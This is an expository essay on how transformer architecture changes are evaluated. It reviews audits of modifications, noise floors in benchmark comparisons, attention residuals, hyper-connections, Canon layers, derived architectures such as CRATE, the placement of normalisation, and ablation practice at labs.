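
Of the 51 variants in the main results, 15 ended with a lower loss than the baseline, some only slightly. Most of the useful changes were minor (a new activation function or normalisation), added parameters or computation, or came from people who had worked in the same codebase. The last group suggests that a gain can depend on unreported details of the code.

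Some of the winners, including RMSNorm, SwiGLU and mixtures of experts, are now standard in the largest open models. One of these models, Kimi K3, has more than 12,000 times as many parameters as the 2021 baseline. Wide adoption is some evidence that a gain in a small model can hold in a far larger one, though it isn't a controlled comparison.

To measure how much the loss varies by chance, Narang and colleagues also trained each variant five times for the first eighth of the full run. The baseline's loss at that point was 2.182, with a standard deviation of 0.005, and SwiGLU's was 2.127, a difference far larger than chance variation. They didn't measure chance variation in the task scores. GELU had the same final loss as the baseline but scored 4 points higher on SuperGLUE, so a gap of that size may be mostly chance.

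They considered five explanations for the poor results:

1. **The codebase was unusual.** They thought this unlikely, because one of the original transformer's inventors had written its transformer code and it had produced record results.
2. **The tasks were unusual.** The tests covered most common uses of the transformer at the time.
3. **The new designs needed different settings.** They tried 25 configurations of the Universal Transformer, and only two beat the first attempt. The best lowered its early loss from 2.40 to 2.265, still well short of the baseline's 2.182.
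4. **The code contained mistakes.** They asked the inventors of 12 techniques to check it. Six replied, and all six confirmed that it was correct.
5. **The improvements don't transfer** to other code and other tasks. They found this the most plausible.

The third explanation is harder to dismiss than one case study suggests. Narang and colleagues switched to another optimisation algorithm for two of the variants because it worked much better.

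### A noise floor for task scores

Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B*, repeated the comparison at the Chinese company Tencent with newer modifications and larger models. They tested 19 modifications against a Llama-style baseline with 1.2 billion parameters, training every model on the same 23 billion tokens with the same settings. They mainly measured average accuracy on 12 tests of reading, reasoning and knowledge.

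To measure how much scores vary by chance, they trained the baseline three times from different random starting points. The three runs scored 48.2%, 48.2% and 48.5%, with a standard deviation of about 0.2 points, which is the *noise floor*. A modification had to differ from the baseline's average by more than two standard deviations, or about 0.4 points, to count as better or worse. Six modifications did better, six did worse and seven were indistinguishable.

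If none of the modifications had any effect and each of the 19 comparisons had a 5% chance of passing, the probability of at least one false result would be 1 − 0.95¹⁹, or 62%. The Bonferroni correction reduces this risk by dividing the 5% by the number of tests, which gives a threshold of 0.26% for each. Two gains and five losses met this threshold. The gains were Softpick, which sets below-average attention weights to zero, and HybridNorm, which normalises before attention but after the feed-forward layer.

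Even these two gains are less certain than the correction implies, because the calculation treats the standard deviation as known, and an estimate from three runs can easily be far off. Zhao and colleagues also trained Softpick three times and ran a test that allows for the small number of runs. It gave a probability of 0.53%, which is above the corrected threshold. Softpick probably still helps a little, since all three of its runs beat all three baseline runs. They trained HybridNorm only once at this size.

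Scores on individual tests were also noisier than the average. When Zhao and colleagues retrained the baseline on different chips, the average barely changed, but the score on one reading test changed by 2.9 points. The baseline scored 27% on MMLU, little better than guessing on a multiple-choice test with four options per question, so MMLU scores were of little use for comparing designs.

### From 1.2 to 3 billion parameters

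Zhao and colleagues then trained the baseline and 12 of the modifications at 3 billion parameters. The table shows the difference from the baseline's average accuracy, in percentage points.

| Modification | What it changes | 1.2 billion | 3 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| QK-Norm + GeGLU | Normalises queries and keys, and gates the feed-forward layer with GELU | +0.34 | +1.69 |
| QK-Norm | Normalises queries and keys | +0.53 | +1.39 |
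| Selective attention + QK-Norm | Combines the two | +0.23 | +1.18 |
| Selective attention | Lets some heads lower the scores of distracting tokens | +0.45 | +1.07 |
| Sandwich Norm | Normalises before and after each layer | +0.51 | +0.99 |
| Softpick | Sets below-average attention weights to zero | +0.93 | +0.95 |
| ReLU² | Squares the output of an ungated activation function | +0.49 | +0.93 |
| HybridNorm | Normalises after the feed-forward layer | +0.67 | Diverged |
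| Hyper-connections (simplified) | Adds a second residual stream | −2.03 | Diverged |
| Attention residuals | Weights the outputs of earlier layers | −6.11 | −6.67 |
| SSMax | Scales attention scores with the length of the text | −6.21 | Diverged |
| Sigmoid attention | Weights each token independently of the others | −16.12 | −18.03 |

Every modification that finished training stayed on the same side of the baseline, including all seven that had scored above it. The two that had failed did so again. The order among the seven changed a good deal, with Softpick falling from first to sixth. Rankings also changed with size in Google's 2022 comparison of ten designs. Small tests therefore seem more reliable for checking whether a change helps than for picking the best of several helpful changes.

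The seven gains are not independent, however, because Zhao and colleagues trained the 3-billion-parameter baseline only once. If that run did worse than usual by chance, all seven gains look too large. Both sizes also trained on the same 23 billion tokens, so the comparison changed the amount of training per parameter along with size, from 19 tokens in the smaller models to fewer than 8 in the larger ones.

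HybridNorm, one of the two changes that still showed a gain after the correction, failed to train at 3 billion parameters. In three attempts with different random starts, training collapsed after 2,800 to 3,500 of 44,000 steps. Normalising after a layer is known to make deep stacks harder to train, and the larger model had 28 blocks instead of 24. It was also wider but used the same learning rate, which may have been too high because the best rate usually falls as width grows. Zhao and colleagues accept that training might have succeeded with other settings.

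### When the loss hides a failure

Judged by loss alone, two of the worst modifications would have looked only slightly worse than the baseline.

| Design | Loss | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 2.489 | 48.3% |
| Sigmoid attention | 2.547 | 32.2% |
| SSMax | 2.563 | 42.1% |
| Attention residuals | 2.817 | 42.2% |

SSMax and attention residuals reduced accuracy by about the same amount, although attention residuals raised the loss by 13% and SSMax by only 3%. Closing a 2% or 3% gap in loss can take over 50% more compute, but a gap of that size gives no reason to expect a 16-point drop in accuracy.

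The loss is an average over every token in the text, and most tokens are fairly easy to predict from the words just before them, so a model can have a low loss and still fail at a rarer skill. In the LAMBADA test, for example, a model must predict the last word of a passage, which often requires finding one particular word much earlier. The baseline got 42% right, and the model with sigmoid attention got almost none. Zhao and colleagues attribute this gap to the fact that softmax divides a fixed total weight among tokens, so a head can concentrate on one token, while sigmoid attention spreads its weight more widely.

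Their implementation made this worse by dividing each sigmoid weight by the length of the text. At 1,024 tokens, no token can have a weight above about 0.001, so looking up a single word produces only a very faint signal. SSMax may have had the opposite problem. As they describe it, the layer starts by multiplying the attention scores by about 8.2, which makes the weights much more concentrated than the baseline's, although they state that the two match.

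The task figures are also inconsistent. Zhao and colleagues write that sigmoid attention lost 3 to 8 points on each of the other 11 tests. Together with the collapse on LAMBADA, those losses average at most 11 points, not the reported 16. For SSMax, they describe losses of 1.4 to 2.5 points on nearly every test, which cannot average the reported 6. The large drops may well be real, but the breakdown doesn't fully explain them.

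### Attention residuals

In an ordinary transformer, the input to each layer is the token's embedding plus the outputs of all earlier layers, each with a weight of 1. This sum grows with depth, so each new output makes less difference, and later layers must produce larger outputs to have any influence. *Attention Residuals* (Kimi Team, 2026), from Moonshot, compares this summing to a recurrent layer, which also compresses everything before it into one vector. The paper proposes using attention across layers, as the transformer already does across the text.

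If v₀ is the embedding and vᵢ the output of layer i, the input to layer l becomes

hₗ = Σ αᵢ vᵢ

αᵢ = softmax over i of (wₗ · RMSNorm(vᵢ))

Each layer has one learned query, wₗ, which is the same for every token. The vectors it is compared with differ from token to token, so the weights do too. In trained models, most layers give the largest weight to the layer just before them, but some also draw on early layers or the embedding.

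Large training runs spread a model's layers across many chips, and sending every layer's output to all later layers would require too much communication between them. Moonshot therefore divides the layers into about eight groups, adds up the outputs within each group as usual, and applies attention only to the group totals and the current group's partial sum. This version adds less than 4% to training time and less than 2% to text generation time.

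The Kimi Team tested attention residuals in mixture-of-experts models of five sizes, with 194 to 528 million active parameters. The grouped version lowered the loss by 0.020 to 0.026 at every size. The fitted exponents were almost identical, 0.058 with attention residuals and 0.057 without, so the gain is roughly the same as training with 1.25 times as much compute, regardless of size. If compute budgets grow 4.1-fold a year, this gain equals about two months of growth.

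A larger test used Moonshot's Kimi Linear design, with 48 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion training tokens. The new version scored higher on 14 of 15 benchmarks and tied on the other. The biggest gain was on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, from 36.9 to 44.4. That set has only 198 questions, so the gain is about 15 questions, and the Kimi Team reports no repeated runs for these scores. The gains across nearly all the benchmarks are better evidence than any single result. This experiment was separate from the Kimi Linear model that Moonshot had released, which uses ordinary residual connections, according to Sebastian Raschka's page of notes, also titled *Attention Residuals*.

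### Hyper-connections

Hyper-connections, which Zhu and colleagues proposed in 2024, keep several residual streams side by side instead of one. DeepSeek-V4 has four. With the streams as the rows of a matrix X, each layer F updates them by

X ← BX + C F(AX)

A combines the four streams into one vector of ordinary width as the layer's input. C sets how much of the layer's output goes into each stream, and B mixes the streams. This lets the model carry more information from layer to layer without wider layers.

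The mixing can make training unstable, because the model applies a new B at every layer. V4-Pro has 122 layers, counting attention and feed-forward layers separately. If each B enlarged a signal by 10%, the signal would grow about 110,000-fold by the last layer. DeepSeek reports that training with the original method was often unstable when many layers were stacked.

The *manifold-constrained* version, mHC, requires B to have no negative entries and each of its rows and columns to sum to 1. If two streams hold the values 10 and 2, and each keeps 70% of its own value and takes 30% of the other's, they become 7.6 and 4.4, with the same total. Such mixing cannot enlarge a signal, however many layers repeat it. To get such a matrix, DeepSeek makes all the entries positive and then rescales the columns and rows in turn, 20 times over. It also keeps the entries of A between 0 and 1 and those of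 C between 0 and 2.

Zhao and colleagues write that DeepSeek-V3 used hyper-connections, but DeepSeek's own report lists mHC, a form of hyper-connections, among V4's changes to V3's design. The report describes mHC as an upgrade to conventional residual connections, and both V4-Pro and V4-Flash use it. Zhao and colleagues also write that Zhu and colleagues found gains in a model with 671 billion parameters. That is V3's size, so the claim probably comes from the same mix-up, and it shouldn't count as evidence that hyper-connections work only in very large models.

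Two groups outside DeepSeek have tested the method against ordinary residual connections. In Moonshot's small-scale experiments, a light version of mHC lowered the loss by 0.019 to 0.026, about as much as attention residuals did. Zhang, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Design of Hyper-Connections*, trained mixture-of-experts models with 15 billion parameters, 1 billion of them active. The loss was 1.678 with ordinary connections, 1.660 with the original hyper-connections and 1.659 with mHC. The average score on five benchmarks rose from 52.4 with ordinary connections to 55.8 with the original hyper-connections and 55.0 with mHC.

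Zhang and colleagues also found that DeepSeek's constrained mixing contributes almost nothing. The loss was 1.660 with only learned reading and writing and no mixing. They add that Tencent, where Zhao and colleagues work, uses this simpler form in a preview of its Hy4 model.

Slower training can cancel much of the benefit. DeepSeek puts the extra time at 6.7% of a training stage, but Zhang and colleagues measured 7% to 27% over whole training runs, mainly because the chips have to read and write four streams instead of one. If loss falls with compute as in the Kimi Team's fit, reducing it from 1.678 to 1.659 is equivalent to using about 1.22 times as much compute. A 27% increase in training time would outweigh that gain. Zhang and colleagues' simplified version adds only 2.4% to the time at the largest size they timed.

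### Why the audit disagrees with the developers

| Test | Models | Attention residuals | Hyper-connections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi Team | Mixtures of experts, 194 to 528 million active parameters | Loss 0.020 to 0.026 lower | Loss 0.019 to 0.026 lower |
| Zhang and colleagues | Mixture of experts, 15 billion parameters | Not tested | Loss 0.018 to 0.019 lower |
| Zhao and colleagues | Dense, 1.2 billion parameters | Loss 0.33 higher | Accuracy 2.0 points lower |

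The Kimi Team's results make it unlikely that the benefits appear only in larger models, as Zhao and colleagues suggest they might. By the rule of six, the Kimi Team's small models took between 4.5 × 10¹⁹ and 3.8 × 10²⁰ operations to train, and the audit's took 1.7 × 10²⁰, which is within that range. The Kimi Team's small models also had only 12 to 17 blocks, fewer than the audit's 24, so a lack of depth does not explain the audit's result either.

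Poor settings are a more plausible cause, but only a partial one. In its small-scale tests, the Kimi Team chose the learning rate and other settings for the baseline and reused them for the new designs, which still outperformed it. A design that needed special tuning should have lost some or all of its advantage in those tests. But the audit's baseline used quite different settings, including a learning rate about a tenth to a seventh as high, and these may have suited the new designs less well.

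The implementation is enough to explain the conflict over hyper-connections. Zhao and colleagues' code could not change what a layer takes as input, so they built a simplified version with two streams. One is the ordinary residual stream, and the other keeps a running average of the layers' outputs and adds some of it back. Unlike the original, this version doesn't mix the streams or learn what each layer should take from them, so it lacks most of what Zhang and colleagues found useful. We can infer very little from its failure about the designs that DeepSeek and Tencent use.

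Attention residuals are harder to explain. Zhao and colleagues state that they checked their code line by line against Moonshot's formula, but their description differs from it in two places. They start the queries at small random values, although the Kimi Team insists on starting them at zero, and they divide the scores by the square root of the width.

Neither difference looks large enough to explain why the model ended up 0.33 nats behind the baseline. At a width of 2,048, the division makes the random starting scores tiny, so the weights begin almost equal. Equal weights average all earlier outputs, whereas an ordinary transformer sums them, but the two have the same effect because every layer normalises its input. The division also slows learning, because a query has to grow about 45 times as large to produce the same preference. But even if the weights stayed almost equal throughout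 training, the model should roughly match the baseline.

A third possibility is that the two teams mixed different things. In Moonshot's formula, vᵢ is only what layer i adds. Zhao and colleagues describe mixing "the output of layer i", which could mean the same thing or, as in many codebases, the running total up to that point. Averaging running totals would count the earliest layers many times and the latest only once.

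*Delta Attention Residuals* (2026), which proposes a variant of the method, also treats the choice of which vectors to mix as critical. Another developer has adopted Moonshot's grouped version in a mixture-of-experts model with 80 billion parameters. Its report, *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), describes groups that each span four transformer blocks. This adoption suggests that a team outside Moonshot got the method to work, but it doesn't show how large the gain is.

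The method therefore probably works in mixtures of experts when implemented as Moonshot describes, but may be easy to implement incorrectly. The Kimi Team tested it only in mixtures of experts, so dense models may also benefit less. Training a dense model with Moonshot's own code would help separate the two explanations.

### Does a shared recipe favour the baseline?

Audits of this kind train every design with the same settings, which usually come from years of work on the standard transformer. A new design can score poorly because it is worse or because it needed a different learning rate. For example, LayerScale, another modification in the 2026 audit, multiplies each layer's output by learned factors that start at 0.0001. Its inventors tuned their training settings together with that value. Zhao and colleagues used that value without those settings, and LayerScale scored 0.9 points below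 the baseline.

The best model shape can also differ between architectures. The Kimi Team tested 25 combinations of depth, width and number of heads, and found that the ordinary transformer did best when its width was about 60 times the number of blocks. With attention residuals, the best ratio was about 45, which means a deeper, narrower model. A comparison that used the ordinary transformer's best shape for both would understate the gain from attention residuals.

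Narang and colleagues reply that a useful improvement shouldn't depend much on the settings, and that if settings were the main problem, at least a few more of their variants would have done well by chance. Zhao and colleagues add that tuning each method separately would bring back the problem they wanted to remove, which is that a method can look better only because someone tuned it harder. They point out that QK-Norm and Softpick did better under the shared recipe, so the recipe doesn't rule out improvement.

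These replies are convincing for a developer who wants a part that can go straight into an existing model. They are less convincing about which design is better when each has its best settings. A gain under settings chosen for the baseline is strong evidence for the new design, because those settings put it at a disadvantage, but a loss may only mean that nobody has found the right settings for it.

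Tuning every design, including the baseline, by the same amount would remove most of the bias. Each 1.2-billion-parameter run took about 16 hours on eight chips. Trying five learning rates for the baseline and each of the 19 modifications would take 100 runs, or about 67 days on the same eight chips. A large laboratory could easily afford this, but Zhao and colleagues write that even eight more runs were beyond their budget.

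## Is architecture design still trial and error?

Critics say that developers choose the parts of a transformer block by trial and error, adopting a part because it improved results in a test run, even though no theory predicted the improvement. The improvement can still be real, but if nobody can explain it, developers have little guidance on what to try next.

### An unexplained success

SwiGLU, the gated feed-forward layer in most large open models, is the best-known example. In *GLU Variants Improve Transformer*, Shazeer (2020) tried several feed-forward layers in Google's T5 model, narrowing the gated ones to keep the parameters and computation equal. The table gives, for each layer, the model's loss at filling in missing text.

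| Layer | Gated | Loss after 65,536 steps | Loss after 524,288 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU (baseline) | No | 1.997 | 1.677 |
| GELU | No | 1.983 | 1.679 |
| Swish | No | 1.994 | 1.683 |
| Bilinear (no activation function) | Yes | 1.960 | 1.648 |
| ReGLU | Yes | 1.953 | 1.645 |
| SwiGLU | Yes | 1.944 | 1.636 |
| GEGLU | Yes | 1.942 | 1.633 |

Shazeer offered no explanation and credited the results to "divine benevolence". But the bilinear layer, which has no activation function, achieves about 70% of SwiGLU's gain over the baseline, so most of the benefit seems to come from multiplying the two expansions of each vector together.

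The gain is well supported. Repeated short runs varied by only 0.003 to 0.010, and Narang and colleagues found the gain again in their 2021 audit. The choice of SwiGLU over GEGLU has much less support, because the two differ by only 0.003. *The Devil is in the Condition Numbers* (2026), which tries to explain the gain through gating's effect on optimisation, still describes the theoretical reasons as "poorly understood".

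### Where leading models disagree

If developers had a theory of good design, we might expect their models to converge. On some parts they have not:

- **Word order.** Kimi K3 has no position encoding in any layer. Raschka notes that other recent designs tend to use rotary encoding in local attention layers and none in global ones, while DeepSeek-V4 rotates part of each vector.
- **Activation functions.** Most large models use SwiGLU, but DeepSeek limits its output and would like to replace it. In the 2026 audit by Zhao and colleagues, GeGLU (another name for GEGLU) combined with normalised queries and keys did best at 3 billion parameters.
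- **Layer ratios.** Google's Gemma 2 has one sliding-window layer for each full-attention layer, and Gemma 3 has five. The French company Mistral dropped sliding windows from Mistral Small 3.1. Kimi K3 has about three recurrent layers for each attention layer.

Even tests of the same component can conflict. Raschka reports that in DeepSeek's tests, grouped-query attention did worse than giving each head its own keys and values, while in Meta's tests the two did about equally well.

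Disagreement among developers is weaker evidence of ignorance than it seems, because several options may be equally good. Google found that sliding windows hardly affected Gemma 3's quality, which would leave developers free to choose the ratio of sliding-window to full-attention layers by how much memory and computation it requires. Designs also differ because models have different purposes, and one built for phones has to use less memory than one built for a data centre. Still, a good theory would let developers predict which choices matter, which they now learn from test runs.

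### The call for one mathematical framework

The most ambitious critics want to derive architectures from mathematics. In the position paper *Categorical Deep Learning is an Algebraic Theory of All Architectures*, Gavranović, Lessard and colleagues (2024) call a framework for deriving every neural network one of the field's "most coveted aims". They object that researchers describe a network either by the constraints it should satisfy or by the operations that implement it, without connecting the two.

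The constraint approach already works well for symmetry. Suppose that an image has two pixels and that a layer multiplies it by a 2 × 2 matrix. If the layer should treat both positions alike, swapping the pixels before the layer must give the same result as swapping them afterwards:

f(swap(x)) = swap(f(x))

This holds only if the rows of the matrix are (a, b) and (b, a), so the layer has two free weights instead of four. The same reasoning applied to shifts on a larger grid gives the convolution, the standard layer for images.

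Symmetries have to be reversible, however, and many algorithms are not. A program that finds the shortest route between two places, for example, discards all the other routes. Gavranović and colleagues therefore use category theory, a branch of mathematics about how operations combine, whether or not they are reversible. In their framework, the symmetry rule above is a special case of a more general condition. The framework also covers ordinary data structures. A list is either empty or an item followed by another list, and this definition leads to a recurrent network, which processes one item at a time. The definition of a branching tree leads to a network that combines its inputs in pairs.

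So far, the framework has given existing designs a common language. The paper presents no new language model and no prediction of which designs would train best. Constraints can rule out some designs, but they don't rank the rest. SwiGLU and GEGLU, for example, both process each token separately and satisfy the same symmetries, so a developer needs an experiment or a theory of training to choose between them.

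### Predicting quality from small tasks

Other critics accept that design needs experiments but want more informative ones that need less compute. Poli, Thomas and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanistic Design and Scaling of Hybrid Architectures*, complain of "an opaque development process guided by heuristics and individual experience". They propose first testing each design on six small artificial tasks. In one, the model sees pairs such as "a 4, b 7, c 1" and must give the right number when a letter returns. The pairs change with every sequence, so the model can't memorise them. Other tasks add irrelevant tokens, or require the model to copy selected tokens, compress a sequence into one vector or learn fixed facts.

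Poli and colleagues tested 21 designs using two-block models that take minutes to train. They tuned the learning rate separately for each design and gave the recurrent ones equal amounts of memory. They then trained more than 500 language models, with 70 million to 7 billion parameters, to see whether results on the small tasks predicted how well these models performed.

In a case study, Poli and colleagues improved Hyena, a layer built on long convolutions, in several steps, such as mixing in attention layers. At least among these related designs, versions that scored higher on the tasks also predicted real text better. The new hybrids had up to 20% lower perplexity (e raised to the power of the loss) than earlier designs trained with the same compute. A 20% reduction corresponds to a loss 0.22 nats lower. Hybrids did best with attention in 25% of their layers, close to Kimi K3's 26%, though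 the match may be a coincidence.

The correlation was noisier between different families of design, which is the comparison a developer needs when considering a replacement for attention. The rankings also changed when the models processed individual bytes instead of tokens. Two-block models can't test a design whose benefits depend on depth, such as attention residuals.

Later researchers still use the method but sometimes make weaker claims for it. *Improved state mixing in higher-order and block diagonal linear recurrent networks* (2026) uses three of Poli and colleagues' tasks to compare recurrent layers. *CogScale* (2026) offers 14 tasks as a "sanity check" before expensive training. A sanity check is easier to defend than a forecast, because failure at a basic task is a good reason not to scale up a design, even if success doesn't guarantee good performance.

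### Canon layers

*Physics of Language Models: Part 4.1* (Allen-Zhu, 2025) argues that ordinary tests are too noisy to compare architectures reliably at the size most universities can afford, about 1.3 billion parameters and 100 billion tokens. Changing only the random starting point can move a benchmark score by 2 to 4 points, as much as many published gains. Larger runs cost too much to repeat for every idea, so design often relies on "heuristics and guesswork".

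Allen-Zhu instead trains small models from scratch on five artificial tasks. One tests reasoning depth. The model reads a shuffled set of links between items and must name the item several links ahead, without writing down the steps. The others test reasoning over branching dependencies, storage of facts, mental arithmetic and grammar-like structure.

These tests led to *Canon layers*, which mix each token's vector with those of the three tokens before it:

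h′ₜ = hₜ + w₀ ⊙ hₜ + w₁ ⊙ hₜ₋₁ + w₂ ⊙ hₜ₋₂ + w₃ ⊙ hₜ₋₃

Here hₜ is the vector at position t, each w is a learned vector of weights, and ⊙ multiplies entry by entry.

Suppose a text contains "Ann 1987", and the model must predict the year when "Ann" appears again. Attention can match the second "Ann" to the first, but the year is one position later, so a transformer usually needs one layer to copy "Ann" into the vector for "1987" and another to find that vector. A Canon layer does the copying directly. On the artificial tasks, Canon layers at least doubled the reasoning depth that transformers reached. But in ordinary training at 1.3 billion parameters and 100 billion tokens, the gain for a standard transformer was too small to distinguish from chance.

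Allen-Zhu then trained 64 larger models at Meta and described them in *Physics of Language Models: Part 4.2*, a paper posted in November 2026. The table compares a Llama-style transformer with a version with Canon layers. For each test, it shows the better score from two learning rates.

| Parameters and training tokens | Average of 13 tests | MMLU | Tokens saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 billion, 1 trillion | 57.7 → 58.9 | 44.5 → 47.0 | 25% |
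| 1.3 billion, 2 trillion | 57.7 → 58.7 | 45.5 → 46.8 | 37% |
| 3 billion, 1 trillion | 62.3 → 63.8 | 53.2 → 56.1 | 32% |
| 8 billion, 1 trillion | 66.9 → 67.7 | 60.6 → 62.4 | 28% |

The last column shows how much earlier the Canon model first reached the ordinary model's final score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. MMLU scores jump by 2 to 3 points during training, so these percentages are approximate. The gain is more certain, because in all four settings the worst Canon run beat the best ordinary run on the 13-test average. Canon layers lengthen each training step by 2% to 3%, which leaves a net saving of about a quarter of the training time at 8 billion parameters. Compute budgets growing at the 4.1-fold yearly rate would provide an equivalent gain in roughly two and a half months.

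This is the best evidence so far that small artificial tasks can predict which change will help a large model. Part 4.1 appeared in May 2025, before Allen-Zhu released the larger transformers that July. The tasks also led to the more surprising prediction that, with Canon layers, a simple form of linear attention would match the more complex Gated DeltaNet. The two scored within 0.3 points of each other on the 13-test average at every model size. But Allen-Zhu added the Gated DeltaNet tests in a later version of Part 4.1, so it is less clear that this prediction came before the result.

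The evidence has other weaknesses. The Canon version also applies rotary encoding to only a quarter of each head's dimensions, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the new layers. One researcher designed the tasks, the layers and the large tests. On the small tasks, transformers learned to chain facts together faster than recurrent models did, but this difference remains untested in large models. After ordinary training, none of the 64 models could reliably answer even a two-step question of this kind without writing out the steps. Allen-Zhu concludes that artificial tasks distinguish designs better than ordinary training does. That may be right, but nobody can yet check it for skills like this one, where the claim matters most.

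Two much larger open models, Inkling with 975 billion parameters and Marin with 535 billion, now include similar short convolutions. The idea is older than Canon layers, so their developers may have got it elsewhere. Primer, the 2021 transformer found by automated search, already applied a short convolution to queries, keys and values.

### Deriving the block from an objective

A more theoretical approach starts with a mathematical goal and works out which layers would achieve it. Yu, Buchanan and colleagues (2023), in *White-Box Transformers via Sparse Rate Reduction*, object that the transformer "is empirically designed and lacks a rigorous mathematical interpretation". Their replacement, CRATE, should make its token vectors as large as possible on this measure:

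R(Z) − Rᶜ(Z) − λ × (number of non-zero entries in Z)

Z is the matrix of all token vectors. R(Z) estimates how much information it takes to store them to a given precision, and is larger when they point in different directions. For two vectors of length 1 in a plane, with the precision set to 1, R is 0.55 nats if they are identical and 0.69 if they are perpendicular. Rᶜ estimates the same quantity when the model sorts the information into several simpler groups of directions. A high score therefore means that the vectors are varied overall but simple within each group. The last term raises the score when the vectors have many zeros, and λ sets its weight.

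Each CRATE block improves this score in two steps:

1. It changes the vectors slightly in the direction that lowers Rᶜ. After some approximations, the formula for this step is almost the same as multi-head attention, with one head for each group of directions. But it uses the same matrix for queries, keys and values.
2. It makes the vectors sparser with a standard method from signal processing. This step multiplies by a learned matrix and sets negative numbers to zero, much like a feed-forward layer.

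Training still sets the matrices in the usual way. Measurements in *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) indicate that each layer makes the vectors more compressed and more sparse, which is what the layers were derived to do.

On images, CRATE came close to a standard vision transformer. *Improving Neuron-level Interpretability with White-box Language Models* (Bai and Ma, 2024) applied it to language, with models of up to 12 layers, about the size of the smallest GPT-2. Individual neurons were easier to interpret, by up to 103% on one measure, but the models didn't outperform GPT-2 at predicting text and learned more slowly. To make the comparison fair, Bai and Ma widened the second step fourfold to match GPT-2's feed-forward layer, a proportion that comes from the transformer and not from the objective.

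CRATE offers one possible reason why something like attention works, but it came six years after attention, and its literal version has not outperformed the original. The same method can also produce most existing forms of linear attention if the objective and the optimisation method are changed, according to the survey *Beyond the Black Box* (2026). If almost every layer can be derived from some objective, a derivation alone is little reason to prefer one layer over another.

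Derived designs can also be hard to enlarge. *Scaling Probabilistic Transformer via Efficient Cross-Scale Hyperparameter Transfer* (2026) studies another such model, whose internal values are probabilities. The usual muP rules for carrying settings to larger models would rescale those values, making them invalid as probabilities. With adapted rules, the model beat BERT at filling in hidden words and approached the Universal Transformer's performance. However, BERT is an old baseline, and the Universal Transformer did worse than a plain transformer in the 2021 audit.

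### Why normalising first keeps gradients stable

Some architecture choices have explanations. Dividing attention scores by √d has a simple statistical reason, and muP predicts how the best learning rate changes with width. The position of the normalisation is a particularly good example because *On Layer Normalization in the Transformer Architecture* (Xiong, Yang and colleagues, 2020) derived its effect and then tested it.

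They calculated what happens at the start of training, when the parameters are still random. Let d now stand for the model's width. A normalised vector has d entries with a variance of about 1, so its squared length is about d. In their simplified model, the feed-forward layer produces an output with a squared length of d/2, because its cut-off removes half of the signal. The squared length of the attention layer's output is between almost 0 and d, depending on how similar the tokens are.

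If the block normalises last, as in BERT, the sum of the feed-forward layer's input and output has a squared length of 1.5d, which normalisation resets to d in every block. If the block normalises first, the vector running through the stack keeps growing until a final normalisation at the end. Before that, its squared length after L blocks is between (1 + L/2)d and (1 + 3L/2)d.

This growth affects the gradients. Normalisation divides a vector by its size, so a small change to a long vector has less effect on the result. A gradient passing backwards through a normalisation is therefore multiplied by roughly √d divided by the vector's length:

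| Position of normalisation | Factor with 12 blocks | Factor with 96 blocks |
|---|---|---|
| Last | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| First | 0.23 to 0.38 | 0.08 to 0.14 |

With normalisation first, the gradients in the top layer shrink in proportion to 1/√L, where L is the number of layers. Gradients also stay a similar size throughout the stack, because the residual additions carry them down. With normalisation last, gradients are large near the output and weaker further down, so a learning rate that suits the lower layers can be too high for the top ones. Developers deal with this by starting with a tiny learning rate and raising it over thousands of steps, which is called warm-up.

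Xiong and colleagues predicted that models that normalise first wouldn't need a warm-up. In German-to-English translation, the older design's score on BLEU, a standard scale, was about 34 with a warm-up and 8.45 without one. The newer design reached about 34 without a warm-up, in 9 passes through the data instead of 15. In a version of BERT, it also trained at three times the original's learning rate, a rate at which the original failed to train.

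The theory explains a choice that developers had already made, since GPT-2 normalised before each sublayer in 2019. But unlike Shazeer's results, it led to a new prediction that came true. It also accounts for the growth of the running vector, the problem that Moonshot's attention residuals address.

It describes only the start of training, though, not the quality of the finished model. Allen-Zhu's Llama-style models normalise first and still warm up the learning rate for thousands of steps. It also hasn't settled where normalisation should go. Ai2's OLMo 2 normalises each layer's output before adding it to the running vector, and Gemma 3 normalises both before and after attention. OLMo 2's developers found that their arrangement made training more stable, but they changed the normalisation of queries and keys in the same test, so the contribution of each change is unknown.

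### How a laboratory decides

Hugging Face's *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025) documents the choices behind SmolLM3, a model with 3 billion parameters. The company, which hosts and builds open models, relies on *ablations*, test runs that change one part of a model and keep the rest fixed. One of the playbook's headings reads "Every big model starts with a small ablation". The procedure is roughly as follows:

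1. Decide what the model is for. SmolLM3 had to run on personal devices with little memory, which ruled out a mixture of experts.
2. Start from a design that already works. According to jianyuh (2025), in *Smol Training Playbook Reading Note*, the main baseline was a model with 1 billion parameters in the style of Llama 3.2.
3. Change the baseline and train it on 45 billion tokens.
4. Keep a change if it helps, or if it saves memory or time without a visible loss of quality.

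Hugging Face's model announcement, *SmolLM3*, reports that grouped-query attention performed as well as attention with separate keys and values for each head in a test with 3 billion parameters and 100 billion tokens. It also made the KV cache much smaller.

By the rule of six, one of the small test runs takes about 2.7 × 10²⁰ operations. Training SmolLM3 on 11 trillion tokens took about 2 × 10²³, so a hundred such tests would add around 14% to the total compute. That is worthwhile if it prevents a bad choice. But these tests are smaller than the ones in which Allen-Zhu could not detect the benefit of Canon layers, so they are better for catching serious mistakes than for finding modest improvements.

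Hugging Face warns that published reports "only show what worked" and make decisions look obvious in hindsight, so a tidy report is not evidence that its developers had a theory behind their choices.

### Is "ad hoc" the right word?

"Trial and error" describes architecture design better than "ad hoc" does. Developers usually can't predict whether a new part will lower the loss until they have trained a model with it. But they test new parts in controlled experiments, changing one part at a time and comparing the result with a fixed baseline. Laboratories often repeat these experiments too few times.

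Engineers can predict how much memory and computation an architecture will need much better than they can predict its quality. They can calculate the size of a KV cache or the number of operations per token before training anything. Most changes to the transformer block since 2018 were meant to save memory or computation, so their main benefit was predictable, and experiments served mainly to check that quality didn't suffer. The description "trial and error" best fits parts such as SwiGLU, which developers adopted because it lowered the loss, though no theory had led them to expect that.

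The work on Canon layers suggests that predictions of how a design will perform at large scale can improve. In a fairer test of small-task predictions, several groups would rank competing designs on small tasks and publish the rankings before anyone trained the large versions. If the rankings held in the large versions for designs from different families, laboratories would have a much better basis for choosing which ideas to test in an expensive training run.

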